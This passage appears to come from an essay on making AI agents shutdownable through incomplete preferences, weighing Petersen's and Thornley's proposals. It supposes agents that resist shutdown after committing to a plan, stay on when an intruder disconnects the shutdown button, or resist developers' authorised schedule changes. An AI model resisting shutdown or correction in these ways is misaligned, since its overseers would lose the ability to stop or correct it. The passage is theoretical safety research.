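The gaps in the agent's preferences also have to last, so following precedents, which protects a shopper, would be dangerous here. An agent that had once chosen to run until Friday could treat that choice as a ranking and resist the next shutdown. Petersen argues that Dynamic Strong Maximality wouldn't gradually fill the gaps in this way if the agent knows all its possible choices from the start. A mule that can't rank hay against water may walk towards the hay, and we can then predict where it will end up, even though it still doesn't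 prefer hay. Petersen also proves that, under the same rule, an agent that discovers choices as it goes along fills no gaps unless new options appear, and that the number of mutually unranked options limits how far the gap-filling can go.

A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that the rule only moves the problem to the first step, when the agent picks a plan and begins to act on it. The objection matters most if that plan involves resisting shutdown, since the fact that the agent could equally have picked another plan wouldn't help anyone trying to switch it off.

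Another weakness, which Thornley himself admits, is that the agent may not resist someone who gives it a preference for staying on, and might even adopt one itself. An agent usually has a reason to protect its preferences, because changing them would lead to choices it now considers worse. But if it comes to prefer one of two outcomes it had not ranked, this leads only to choices it already finds acceptable.

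An agent that follows the status-quo rule will accept a changed default from anyone, not just its developers. An intruder can stop it by pressing the shutdown button, or keep it running by disconnecting the button, because the agent has no preference that would lead it to reconnect the button. Developers would need to protect the default as carefully as they design the agent.

Developers would also face a difficult choice about whether the agent should remember the options it has given up. Suppose an agent is on course to finish 100 reports by Friday. Someone schedules it for shutdown today, then changes the schedule so that it runs until Friday but finishes only 50. The agent can't rank either change against what it had before, so it accepts both and ends up with half the output. If it remembered giving up the chance to finish 100 reports, it would refuse the second change, which would prevent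 this loss. But if the developers had made both changes for good reasons, the agent would be resisting their instructions. They could tell it to disregard options it gave up because of authorised changes, but then anyone who could pass as authorised would be able to exploit it.
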